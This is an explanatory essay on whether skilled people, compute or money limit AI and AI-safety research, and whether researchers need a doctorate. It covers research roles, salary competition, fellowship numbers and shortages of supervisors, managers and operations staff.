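# The talent bottleneck in AI research and whether effective work requires a degree

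## Research roles, doctorates and what a talent bottleneck means

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the study and construction of computer systems that can reason, write, plan or perceive. Most of it now concerns machine learning, in which a program (the "model") learns its abilities from large amounts of data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of this work, alongside universities, government institutes and non-profits.

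Researchers divide the field roughly by purpose. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to keep them from causing serious harm, and includes alignment (getting systems to do what their developers intend), evaluation (measuring what they can and will do) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them). The boundary is loose, and *AI safety technical research*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a good deal of academic work that matters for safety isn't labelled as safety research.

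AI companies and safety organisations have said for years that they lack capable researchers more than money. People dispute whether the supply of skilled people limits the pace of research, as opposed to compute (the computing power used to train, run and experiment on models), funding or management. They also dispute whether someone needs a multi-year degree, especially a doctorate, to do this research well. Both disputes depend on words that people use loosely, starting with "researcher".

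### What AI researchers do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the job inside a large company. Researchers design an improvement to a model and write evaluations to judge whether it helps. They build the infrastructure to test it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that work into the company's main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

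Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gives a finer breakdown in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which is modelled on the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. It lists more than sixty tasks under six headings: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. One group of tasks, "monitoring runs", involves watching a training run in progress, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run working properly again. Four of the six headings cover work that begins only after somebody has chosen and designed the experiment.

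AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now do much of that later work. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. They wrote research code, monitored runs and fixed faults in internal systems. Very little of their output was high-level planning. Of the tasks they completed successfully that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. People at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

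Research teams divided work in a similar way before agents existed. A research lead chooses the questions, filters ideas and directs other people. At FAR.AI, a non-profit safety institute, each lead owns a line of research from end to end. Its job posting *Research Lead* lists the duties as setting an agenda, growing a team, mentoring junior staff, and running projects "where there may be unclear markers of progress or success". One example task is to write an agenda that explains how the proposed work would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

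A research contributor carries out research within a direction that someone else has set. For example, Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists a sample project of running experiments on AI debate, a technique in which models argue against each other so that a judge can more easily tell which is right. The contributor has to get the experiment to work and report the results honestly, but doesn't have to decide whether debate is worth studying.

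Many contributors are research engineers, whose main skill is building software. Anthropic gives the example of building tools that efficiently measure how well new jailbreaks work. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. FAR.AI's *Senior Research Engineer* posting is for someone who will solve hard engineering problems within one of the institute's existing agendas. In practice, the engineer and scientist roles overlap, as the slash in Anthropic's job title suggests, and 80,000 Hours finds the boundary between contributor and lead increasingly blurry at some large labs. But contributors in experimental work need to be very good programmers, while leads program less and need more theoretical understanding and research taste, which is skill at judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in.

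All of these examples come from empirical research, which involves experiments on existing models. A smaller group does theoretical research. They prove theorems, build mathematical frameworks and reason about how future systems might behave. There are fewer jobs in theory, especially for contributors.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The safety field often uses a second classification from MATS, a large fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. MATS staff interviewed 31 senior figures in AI safety in early 2024, and yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues used those interviews to identify three types of researcher in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024).

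- **Iterators** are strong experimenters who run many tests in quick succession, mostly on agendas that already exist, and let each result shape the next test. The central example is Ethan Perez; Neel Nanda and Chris Olah are others. Even an inexperienced Iterator can be useful to a team with a long list of experiments to run.
- **Connectors** create new agendas. They link experimental work to theory and choose experiments on the strength of their own models of the problem. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger are examples. Connectors usually take a long time to produce anything valuable, and it is very hard to tell in advance who will.
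- **Amplifiers** know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work managing people and projects, or communicating. Their effect multiplies that of whoever they work with.

FAR.AI's posting for a *Head of Engineering (Research)* describes an almost purely Amplifier job, although the institute does not use that term. The person hired spends 90% of their time building and managing a technical team and 10% on engineering or other individual work. The team is to grow from 15 people to 30.

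These types describe what a person is good at rather than what an organisation has asked them to do, so Connectors don't correspond neatly to leads, or Iterators to contributors. Perez and Olah lead research, and yams and colleagues argue that Iterators can acquire strong research taste by running experiments and talking to others in the field, though some Iterators never lead a team. An Amplifier may hold a senior title and leave the choice of research questions to a colleague with better taste. The types also become less distinct over a career, as people's skills tend to converge.

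The scheme is relevant to the dispute about training because its three kinds of people develop very differently. Iterators improve by running many experiments. Amplifiers mature mostly in ordinary jobs, often outside AI. Connectors need to read widely and argue at length with other researchers, which takes up those researchers' time. A statement such as "AI research needs more talent" could refer to any of the three, and a doctorate might suit one of them far better than another.

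### What a doctorate is

A doctorate, usually a PhD, is the highest university degree, and students earn it by producing original research. A student works on a narrow problem under a supervisor for several years, writes a thesis and defends it before examiners. In machine learning, the thesis often combines several papers the student has already published at conferences.

The length of a doctorate depends on the country. In the United States, many students enter straight after a bachelor's degree, spend the first year or two partly on courses and qualifying examinations, and finish after five or six years. In the United Kingdom, students commonly take a one-year master's degree first, then start research almost at once and finish the doctorate in three or four years, ending with an oral examination called the viva. Including the master's year, the UK route takes four or five years after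 the bachelor's degree, which narrows the gap between the two systems. 80,000 Hours gives the usual length of a doctorate as four to six years, without distinguishing between countries.

Funded students pay no tuition and receive a modest stipend, so they mainly give up the salary and experience they could have had elsewhere. In January 2026, Anthropic was offering between $315,000 and $340,000 a year for the alignment post described above. That post calls for significant experience, and few new graduates could get it, so the figure overstates what a typical student gives up in the first year of a doctorate, though the comparison is fairer by the fifth.

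Few jobs formally require a doctorate, but professorships and some research posts outside universities do. 80,000 Hours says that the vast majority of research leads in AI safety hold a PhD, though people also become leads by starting as contributors. In theoretical work, a doctorate in mathematics or computer science is common among industry researchers but not always necessary. Anthropic requires "at least a Bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience" for its alignment post, and the same posting lists formal education credentials among the things candidates need not have. A person with the right experience and no degree may therefore apply, but the posting is not evidence of whether such a person would be hired.

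### Shortage, bottleneck and distribution

People who say that AI has a talent problem may be making any of three claims, and each calls for different evidence.

The first meaning of a talent bottleneck is a shortage, in which posts stay unfilled at the going wage. An employer who cannot find an engineer at $150,000 may find several at $300,000, and economists would then say that engineers are expensive, not that they are in short supply. High salaries show that employers value a skill and that few people have it, but every post may still be filled.

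The second claim is that talent is the bottleneck, meaning that increasing talent alone would raise output more than increasing any other input alone. A lab can be short of researchers even when this is false. For example, a company with 100 researchers and 10,000 chips might have ten posts that have stood open for a year. If 10% more researchers would raise its research output by 2%, and 10% more chips would raise it by 7%, then compute is the bottleneck despite the vacancies, and ten new researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. The true numbers depend on how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, for which economists have a standard formula. They also depend on the unit of comparison, because 10% more chips and 10% more staff rarely cost the same.

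People can also be the bottleneck in an organisation that has no shortage of applicants. A small AI safety charity with money for five researchers might attract 200 good applicants and fill every post within weeks. A sixth researcher might still add more to its output than any amount of extra compute, in which case people are the bottleneck inside the organisation. But the charity could hire that researcher with another grant, so the underlying constraint is money. Much of the disagreement over whether AI safety is "talent-constrained" or "funding-constrained" arises because some people look at what limits research output and others at what limits hiring.

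Writers on the subject often switch between calling a role a bottleneck and calling it hard to fill without marking the change. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, calls research management "a substantial bottleneck" and, in the next sentence, says the role can be hard to fill. Both may well be true of research managers, but a role can be hard to fill and still matter little. To show that managers are the bottleneck, one would need evidence that adding a manager to a team increases its output more than adding someone in another role.

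The word "talent" also obscures differences in seniority. 80,000 Hours says that safety research has a strong need for skilled researchers and engineers, but also that jobs are difficult to get "due to a shortage of managers". Both can be true. If each newcomer needs supervision and supervisors are few, organisations will turn away capable juniors while sincerely complaining that they cannot find people. MATS heard a similar account in interviews in late 2025.

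The third claim is that too many skilled people do capabilities work and too few do safety work. The available head counts are crude. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026, including many engineers who do no research. 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people were working in 2022 on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. The ratio between the counts is meaningless because they differ in date and in what they include, and the safety field has grown since 2022, but no reasonable correction would bring them close together.

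Researchers can be unevenly distributed between AI safety and capabilities even when they are plentiful overall. Training new safety researchers reduces the imbalance, and so does persuading capabilities researchers to switch. Switching also leaves fewer people working on capabilities, which people worried about the speed of AI development would see as a second benefit and people who want faster progress would see as a drawback. An uneven distribution does not imply that safety research has a talent bottleneck. A field can be small because it has few supervisors or little money, in which case recruits from capabilities research will find nowhere to work.

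### Teaching and signalling

The dispute about degrees is ambiguous because a degree may teach students new skills, but it may also help employers recognise ability that students already had.

Signalling can work even when a course teaches nothing. Suppose employers cannot observe ability directly and pay graduates more, and the course takes able students less effort than it takes others. If the extra pay is worth the effort for able students but not for the others, only the able students will finish. Employers will then be right to prefer graduates, because they will get better workers by hiring them.

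A doctorate plausibly both teaches people to do research and signals that they can do it. According to an 80,000 Hours guide, its main benefit is probably practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda. The guide also advises that having a PhD, "or being the sort of person that could get one", helps to show that an applicant fits the work. Admission adds to the signal. To enter one of the top twenty machine learning programmes, an applicant probably needs something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference, so those admitted can already do some research when they enrol.

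The high share of doctorates among research leads is therefore weak evidence that the work requires one, because three different explanations would each produce the same share. The degree may have made these people good at leading research, or universities may have picked people who would have been good at it anyway. Employers may also have reserved the posts for people with doctorates, so that equally able people without one never got the chance.

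Students who leave a doctorate late offer one way to tell teaching from signalling. Someone who quits after four years of a five-year doctorate has had most of the training but has no degree. That person should do research about as well as a graduate whether the degree mainly teaches or mainly signals, though if it mainly signals, he or she would have trouble getting hired. The informative comparison is with people of equal ability who never enrolled. They should do worse research than late leavers if the degree mainly teaches, and about equally good research if it mainly signals. This comparison is hard to make because students who quit differ from those who stay, and nobody can measure ability well at the age of 22.

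To the extent that a doctorate teaches something essential, people who skip it have to learn the same thing elsewhere, and the practical question is whether a job or a fellowship (a funded research placement of some months under a mentor) teaches it as well or faster. To the extent that the degree signals ability, people who skip it lose no skill and need only another way to prove what they can do, such as published work or a work test, in which applicants are graded on a sample of the job's real tasks. People could then need the degree to get a post even if they didn't need it to do the work, and an employer with a good enough test could drop the requirement without harming its research.

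## The view that skilled researchers are the scarcest resource

A company with enough money can buy chips, rent data centres and license data, but it cannot hire experienced researchers who don't exist. People who hold this view think the value of those other resources depends on the few people who know how to use them. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on AI pay from 华尔街见闻, quotes a headhunter who lists compute, data and people as the core of competition between models, and who says the first two go to waste without the right people. According to the report, a single full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more. If the team has chosen the wrong method, the company loses far more than several researchers' salaries.

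In safety research, the argument compares the supply of researchers with funding rather than chips. Some organisations say they can raise enough money to grow several times over but can't find the people to hire.

### From conference counts to nine-figure offers

Complaints of a shortage became common in the 2010s, when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) began to work well and few people knew how to do it. *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent*, an October 2017 New York Times report reprinted by Gulf News, put typical pay for AI specialists at $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. That range included both new PhDs and people with less education and a few years' experience. Element AI, a Montreal company, estimated at the time that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide could do serious AI research.

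Non-profits also paid high salaries. In 2016 OpenAI, then a non-profit, paid its top researcher more than $1.9 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*. It spent $11 million that year, over $7 million of it on salaries and benefits.

Element AI then tried to count people in the field more carefully. BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* reports that the company found 22,400 authors at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018, 19% more than in 2017, and that about 4,000 of them were doing research with a notable impact. Element AI (2019) also searched for people who described themselves online as AI specialists. It found 36,524, up from 22,064 a year or so earlier, and concluded that supply still fell far short of demand.

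The three totals differ so much because they count different people. The conference figure may also leave out researchers at private labs and think tanks, as TechHQ's *There's a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity* points out. A head count can't establish a shortage without a matching count of jobs, but the figures do show that the pool was small and growing quickly.

Companies that could not hire enough specialists one at a time bought whole start-ups. Google paid a reported $650 million for DeepMind in 2014, when it had about 50 employees, or about $13 million per employee. Fortune (2018) counted 14 AI acquisitions since 2010 by Alphabet, Google's parent, and 13 by Apple, though the buyers wanted technology as well as staff. DataIQ reports that Magister tracked 11 purchases of companies with fewer than 50 employees, made largely or entirely for the team, at a median price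 of $2.4 million per employee. At that rate, a good AI company with 40 staff would sell for nearly $100 million even if it had almost no revenue.

In later deals, tech companies often hired a company's staff without buying the company. According to LeadDev's *How big tech is winning the battle for AI talent* (2025), Microsoft spent $650 million to license the start-up Inflection AI's technology and hire its key staff, and Amazon made a similar deal for $330 million.

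In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to staff a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, by hiring from its competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported offers that could top $100 million in total compensation for the first year, and cited WIRED for packages of up to $300 million over four years. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that such statements were false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Part of the money replaced shares that recruits gave up by leaving their old employers, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, so the totals overstate the raise. But rivals treated the offers as real. OpenAI improved its own pay, and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that Meta was making such offers and called them cheap compared with the value a company creates. His remark appears in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里。* (宁, 2026), a commentary on who sets the price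 of AI researchers.

Companies that attracted researchers with money did not always keep them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several of Meta's prized recruits had already left by August 2026, some for OpenAI. 宁 cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, while Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150%.

Much the same has happened in China. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the large internet companies within a year, and ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts top annual pay at 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million. 华尔街见闻 reports packages more than five times as large, above 100 million yuan, for a handful of people at each company. Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, the ByteDance unit that builds its main models, and roughly 30 of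 them went to Tencent. Pay has also risen lower down, which is perhaps more telling. Ordinary algorithm researchers now regard 2 million yuan as the baseline, up from 1 million a year earlier. Doctoral interns in the core teams of the biggest companies can earn in two days what the average doctoral intern earned in a month two years before.

### Money without people in AI safety

80,000 Hours made the same argument about safety research in an earlier version of its career advice. It said that talented researchers could draw on academic grants, large philanthropic funders and even money for a doctorate, and that the field mainly needed more people who could use the funding.

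The AI safety field has grown but is still small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical safety research in 2025 and another 500 were doing non-technical work such as policy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The estimate adds up the safety staff at each organisation the author knew of, so it misses any others, and readers promptly named some. It also depends on judgements about which employees of a large AI company count as safety researchers.

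No better number seems to exist. In late April 2026, Zurek gathered every document she could find on hiring in the field for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), and she listed a reliable head count for 2026 among the things missing. The 2025 total is probably well out of date, since fellowships alone expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. But even if the field has doubled again, a few large companies have an office building that could hold everyone in it.

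Well-paid posts have gone unfilled at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do and what risks they pose. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that talent, not money, is the biggest bottleneck in AI safety research. METR had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider report. Barnes said METR would ideally be many times larger and had been able to raise the money for it.

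METR may soon need to share its pool of candidates with a new profession, AI auditing. Several American lawmakers want independent organisations to audit AI companies, but Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff these organisations. A bill in Massachusetts would require an annual audit of each company's compliance and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, said that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards, thinks a concerted effort can overcome the problem.

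Information security is another gap. Zurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI lab jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board called for security skills, and she found very few programmes that teach those skills for AI safety.

These are mostly statements by employers and their allies, and an employer can always say it would hire more good people if they applied. METR's case is stronger than most because it includes a salary. A post that stays empty at half a million dollars suggests a shortage in the ordinary economic sense, though the going rate for these people may be higher than $503,000. Chris Painter, METR's president, said that its pay is close to that of the AI companies but comes without shares, and for someone leaving Anthropic or OpenAI the shares may be worth more than the salary. METR also sets its own hiring bar, and its *Careers* page lists some combination of coding screens,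 take-home work tests, interviews and a paid trial of about two days. The posts could be empty because few people can pass, or because those who can have better offers.

### Why supply responds slowly

In most trades, higher pay leads more people to train, which eases shortages. Many people already want to enter AI research, but the difficulty lies in learning the work.

Gulf News noted in 2017 that the basic ideas of deep learning require little more than school mathematics, and online courses were already teaching them. Expertise required more mathematics and an intuition that some researchers called "a dark art". People develop this intuition by running experiments alongside someone who has already run many.

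Researchers in Chinese companies call this knowledge the "recipe". It includes how large to make the model, how to mix the data, which order to train in, and various small tricks. Much of it comes from failed runs that nobody publishes. 华尔街见闻 compares it to the early semiconductor industry, where manufacturing know-how was hard to write into a patent and companies got it by hiring the engineers who had it.

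To learn how to train the largest models, a person has to work somewhere that trains them. Only a few companies can run experiments on ten thousand chips at once, and only a few people at each company direct such a run. One headhunter estimated that 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. ByteDance's list of core researchers to recruit, drawn up in 2024, had a few hundred names. These figures are the impressions of recruiters, who have an interest in scarcity, but the two roughly agree. The number of places to learn may be falling. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training.

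Universities would normally train more researchers to ease the shortage, but companies have been hiring their teachers. Uber hired 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's AI programme in 2015. In 2017, six of the 20 AI professors at the University of Washington were on leave or partial leave to work for companies, and four of the best-known AI researchers at Stanford had left or taken leave within a few years. Oren Etzioni, who was on leave from the University of Washington to run a non-profit institute, described "a giant sucking sound" of academics leaving for companies.

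When companies hire professors, the supply of new researchers falls only after a delay. A professor with five doctoral students, each of whom takes five years, produces about one new researcher a year. A company that hires her gains one expert immediately, but the field loses about ten over the next decade unless colleagues take on her students or she trains as many people in her new job. Not every professor accepted such an offer. Luke Zettlemoyer, also at Washington, turned down a job at a Google-run lab that he said would have more than tripled his salary, and took a post at Etzioni's institute that let him keep teaching.

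Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, did not expect the shortage to end soon. "It takes many years to train a Ph.D.," he said in 2017. Training time could explain a shortage for about six years. Most students who started a doctorate in 2017 had finished by 2023, and the number of conference authors had been growing by almost a fifth a year when they enrolled, yet top pay in 2025 was far above anything in 2017. Demand may have grown faster than the supply of graduates. Or the shortage may have shifted from people with doctorates to people who had worked on frontier models, which no doctoral student can do on a university's computers. The recruiters' stories fit the second explanation better, at least for the highest-paid posts.

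Poaching partly relieves this kind of scarcity. In 2024 ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had been responsible for multimodal pre-training (training models on images and video as well as text) at Alibaba, and 华尔街见闻 credits him with a rapid breakthrough at ByteDance in that area. After a researcher moves, both companies know the methods that researcher used, but those methods quickly go out of date, and still only a few people can develop new ones.

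### Competition between safety and capabilities

Safety and capabilities teams want many of the same people. Both can use engineers who can find out why a training run failed and scientists who can design a clean experiment on a large model. So when companies bid up salaries for capabilities researchers, safety organisations have to pay more too. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". An older job page listed a senior research post at METR at $276,000 to $420,000. Its top advertised salary has since risen by about a fifth, if the posts are comparable.

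If all 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025 had earned METR's top salary, which most of them surely did not, their combined pay would have been about $300 million a year. WIRED reported that Meta was offering one person as much as $300 million over four years.

Safety organisations outside the AI companies also can't match the shares those companies offer. Axios reports that some researchers want equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible stock market listing. An independent auditor could hardly pay its staff in the stock of a company it audits. METR goes further and refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees, though it accepts computing power from the companies.

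People also move in the other direction. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Painter thinks more company staff would follow if the law gave outside evaluators a settled role. Joining a company isn't always a loss to safety, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ safety researchers. The loss is clearest when someone who would have studied risks takes a job making models more capable. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, so there is much clearer evidence of the competition in salaries than in the number of safety researchers lost to it.

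### What high pay can and can't show

The case that skilled researchers are the scarcest resource in capabilities research relies heavily on pay, on the assumption that companies know what they lack. Companies will spend $100 million on one researcher, and pay has risen even for interns, which is good evidence that demand for researchers exceeds supply. For two main reasons, it doesn't follow that people limit research more than compute does.

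One is rivalry. Ning argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a competitor hired the researcher, so part of the salary works like insurance. Suppose a researcher would add $20 million to the profits of whichever company hires her, and the company that fails to hire her would lose $30 million as customers go to the winner. It then makes sense for each company to offer up to $50 million, even though she would add only $20 million to its profits. If she moves from one lab to the other, the industry has as many researchers as before. Meta's 778 arrivals and 785 departures are an extreme case of this.

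The other reason is that compute makes each researcher more productive. In a simple economic model, research output is R^0.3 × C^0.7, where R is the number of researchers and C is the amount of compute. Compute is the bottleneck by construction because it has the larger exponent. One extra researcher adds 0.3 × (C/R)^0.7 to output. If a company quadruples its compute and keeps the same staff, that amount rises by a factor of about 2.6. The company would then be willing to pay its researchers more than twice as much, even though compute would still be the bottleneck.

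The exponents here are invented and the true ones are disputed, but recruiters explain the salaries in a similar way. A frontier model can cost over $100 million to train, so paying someone several million to save a fraction of the computing bill is cheap. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres, chips and other capital in 2026. With that much hardware to use well, a company might pay extraordinary wages even if it would gain more from another data centre.

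In this simple model, staff's share of the research budget is a better guide than the price of one person, because a company that spends its money well gives each input a share equal to its exponent. OpenAI spent well over half of its budget on people in 2016. The comparable share at the leading companies today is probably much lower, but the $700 billion isn't enough to establish this, because much of that hardware serves customers rather than research.

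Some of the money also pays for the publicity a star researcher brings and the colleagues who follow. A New York Times report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2018) includes the quotation, "When you hire a star, you are not just hiring a star." Axios reports that some researchers expect their expertise to command a premium only briefly, because AI systems may take over more of the work. That gives them a reason to hold out for more money now.

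Surveys that ask researchers whether more colleagues or more chips would speed up their work give more direct evidence of what limits research than salaries do. So does an account from METR, where hiring has little to do with taking customers from a rival. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said that the shortage of people already limits how many questions the team can study, especially about how models reason internally, and that he would be very happy to see the field grow tenfold. His claim concerns lost research as well as unfilled posts, though nobody has measured how much a 36th employee would add.

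## The view that supervisors and organisers are scarcer than recruits

Many people who work on staffing in AI safety think the field attracts plenty of able beginners but is limited by a lack of people to direct their research, run the organisations that employ them and decide which projects to fund. If they are right, training more beginners would achieve little, because most would find nobody to work under. METR, for example, would like to be many times its present size, but it would need people to supervise those it hired.

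Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from safety organisations, which tend to be small and young. It is weak evidence about capabilities teams at large companies.

### Why organisations turn away capable beginners

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They came from AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and foundations, and most of them dealt with technical research rather than policy. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and he doesn't report how many of the 23 described any particular problem. MATS also chose the organisations. But the main finding is awkward for MATS, which supplies beginners, and that makes it a little more believable.

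According to the interviewees, a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. An organisation with few senior researchers therefore has little supervision to offer, even if it has money for more staff. It hires only people who can work almost unsupervised from the start, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda. It also wants strong evidence about a candidate before making an offer, because a bad hire would use up supervision it can't spare.

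The organisation most trusts a reference from somebody who has worked with the candidate and whose judgement it already knows. It gives such a reference more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. It gives little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Beginners need a trusted reference to get supervised work, but they need supervised work to earn that reference. Fellowships are the usual way around this, because a mentor watches each fellow for months. Even so, interviewees said that three months is often too short to tell whether a researcher is independent or does well only under close supervision. The shortage may also sustain itself, since the field will have few senior researchers later if few beginners are supervised now.

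The account doesn't fit every employer. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. AI companies give many of the jobs putting safety methods into products to engineers they already employ, because the work requires software skills that take years in industry to learn.

MATS had examined a similar claim in its 2024 interviews, which yams and colleagues began partly to investigate the common belief that research leadership is the main bottleneck in AI safety. They found the belief only partly accurate. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than having good ideas. Small organisations usually formed around a founder's agenda and had plenty of ideas to work on, but they badly needed managers as they approached 20 staff.

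Managers can be the bottleneck even if the field needs more researchers than managers. Many of the people interviewed in 2024 wanted about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and only one or two Connectors. So even employers who were short of managers wanted five times as many researchers.

### Thousands of fellows and a few hundred supervisors

Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reviews about three years of posts on hiring and reaches a similar conclusion, that the field has strong programmes for young technical researchers but lacks senior people to mentor them. Between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows are due to finish in 2026, and many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The review relies on Teichman's interviews for much of this point, so it isn't independent confirmation. Zurek had been in the field for four months when she published it, and she warns that it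 leans heavily on material from MATS and from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.

Programmes with a 3% acceptance rate turn away fewer than 97 able people for every three they admit, because some applicants are unsuitable and a person rejected by five programmes counts as five rejections.

Zurek also found that many fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, which is hard to reconcile with a surplus of able beginners. For fellowships in policy and governance, she suggests that too few applicants may have met the basic requirements. Technical programmes may have had the same problem, or they may have had money and desks for more fellows but no mentor who wanted to take on an applicant they had doubts about.

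A rough calculation shows how far supervision could fall short. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the number of technical staff was growing by 21% a year, which would bring the 600 of September 2025 to about 750 by late 2026. The remaining assumptions are purely illustrative:

- One in five of the 750, or 150 people, can supervise.
- The other 600 all need supervision, which lasts three years, so about 200 of them become independent each year.
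- Half of 2,250 fellows, or 1,125 people, want a technical safety job and are good enough to do one.

If supervisors are scarcer than recruits, the number of juniors each supervisor can take matters a lot. In comments on the 2024 interviews, yams estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten researchers.

| | Five juniors per supervisor | Ten juniors per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised places in total | 750 | 1,500 |
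| Places already taken | 600 | 600 |
| Places free at the start | 150 | 900 |
| Places that open during the year | 200 | 200 |
| Openings in the first year | 350 | 1,100 |
| Suitable fellows | 1,125 | 1,125 |

With five juniors per supervisor, more than three suitable fellows compete for each opening. With ten, there are almost enough openings for everyone in the first year. The new juniors then fill every place, so only about 200 places open in the second year, when another group of fellows arrives.

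Training juniors to become supervisors adds places, but slowly. Suppose a junior needs three years to become independent and another two to learn to supervise. A fellow who starts work in January 2027 would then take on their first juniors in January 2032. An experienced manager from another field might be useful within months, and 50 such managers with five juniors each would create 250 places.

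The calculation does not account for fellows who found their own organisations, join university groups or return to a degree, and some people probably complete more than one fellowship. The 2025 count is also probably too low. But the same author's estimates imply that the field added only about 100 technical staff a year between 2022 and 2025. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would still be far below the number of fellows now finishing each year.

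Training fellows also takes supervisors' time. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. At that ratio, 2,250 fellows would need nearly 1,900 mentor placements a year. Other programmes must therefore assign more fellows to each mentor, use the same mentors repeatedly or find mentors outside the organisations in the 2025 count.

### Research managers

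Senior researchers can support more people if someone else does part of the supervision. At MATS, a research manager works alongside the mentor, gives feedback, helps to finish the project and supports the fellow's career. 80,000 Hours says that people who have worked as project managers, people managers or executive coaches can be excellent at this without being great researchers. The posts are still hard to fill, because they require management experience and some familiarity with safety research, and most people with that familiarity would rather do research.

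Few new fellows would meet the experience requirements for the job. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) requires two to five years of experience in management, research, governance or mentoring. MATS wants people who lead a team of research managers to have at least three years in management and two in a technical industry.

Other programmes seem to be more flexible. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026) urges researchers who haven't yet found a permanent job to spend about three months as a research manager on a fellowship. Its author had managed six research groups in one winter programme. If this works, the field can turn some of its surplus beginners into managers within a few months. These managers would take over planning and progress meetings from mentors, but probably not the job of judging whether a project is worth doing. MATS's interviewees thought research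 taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

A shortage of managers can also end. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team called managers the most important role it was hiring for and said that management capacity would probably limit its growth. By January 2026, Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability* stated that the team had no open manager posts, although it was still hiring researchers and engineers.

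The posting describes a manager who handles execution, careers and recruitment and works alongside a research lead who manages nobody, but it doesn't explain how the team solved the problem. In 2024 yams had predicted that Anthropic would make the role less demanding if management became a serious enough bottleneck, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people managers from research leads. Anthropic still wanted managers with at least two to five years' experience and listed a salary of $340,000 to $425,000. The bottom of that range equals the top of the range for its alignment research post. A small charity would struggle to pay that much, so Anthropic's success doesn't show that the rest of the field can solve the problem as easily.

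### Operations staff and other generalists

Research organisations also need people to handle their finances, contracts, recruitment, events and programmes. Zurek found these posts among the hardest to fill, though the difficulty varies. An organisation can hire an accountant or a lawyer with no background in AI safety, but it usually wants someone who already knows the field to run a fellowship or advise donors.

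The shortage seems worst in senior posts, such as head of operations. An organisation without one may be unable to hire more researchers, because nobody can run the recruitment or build the systems that a larger staff needs. Zurek, who interviewed five senior operations professionals, describes employers choosing between committed juniors and experienced outsiders who care less about the mission. Vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, but hardly any meet the employer's expectations.

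The field's incentives make this shortage worse. Technical posts usually pay better, and founding or leading an organisation often brings no more status than research. Most students who run university AI safety groups would make natural organisers but plan to become researchers. Fellowships also select strongly for research skills, so someone whose strength is organising people can often enter the field only through personal connections.

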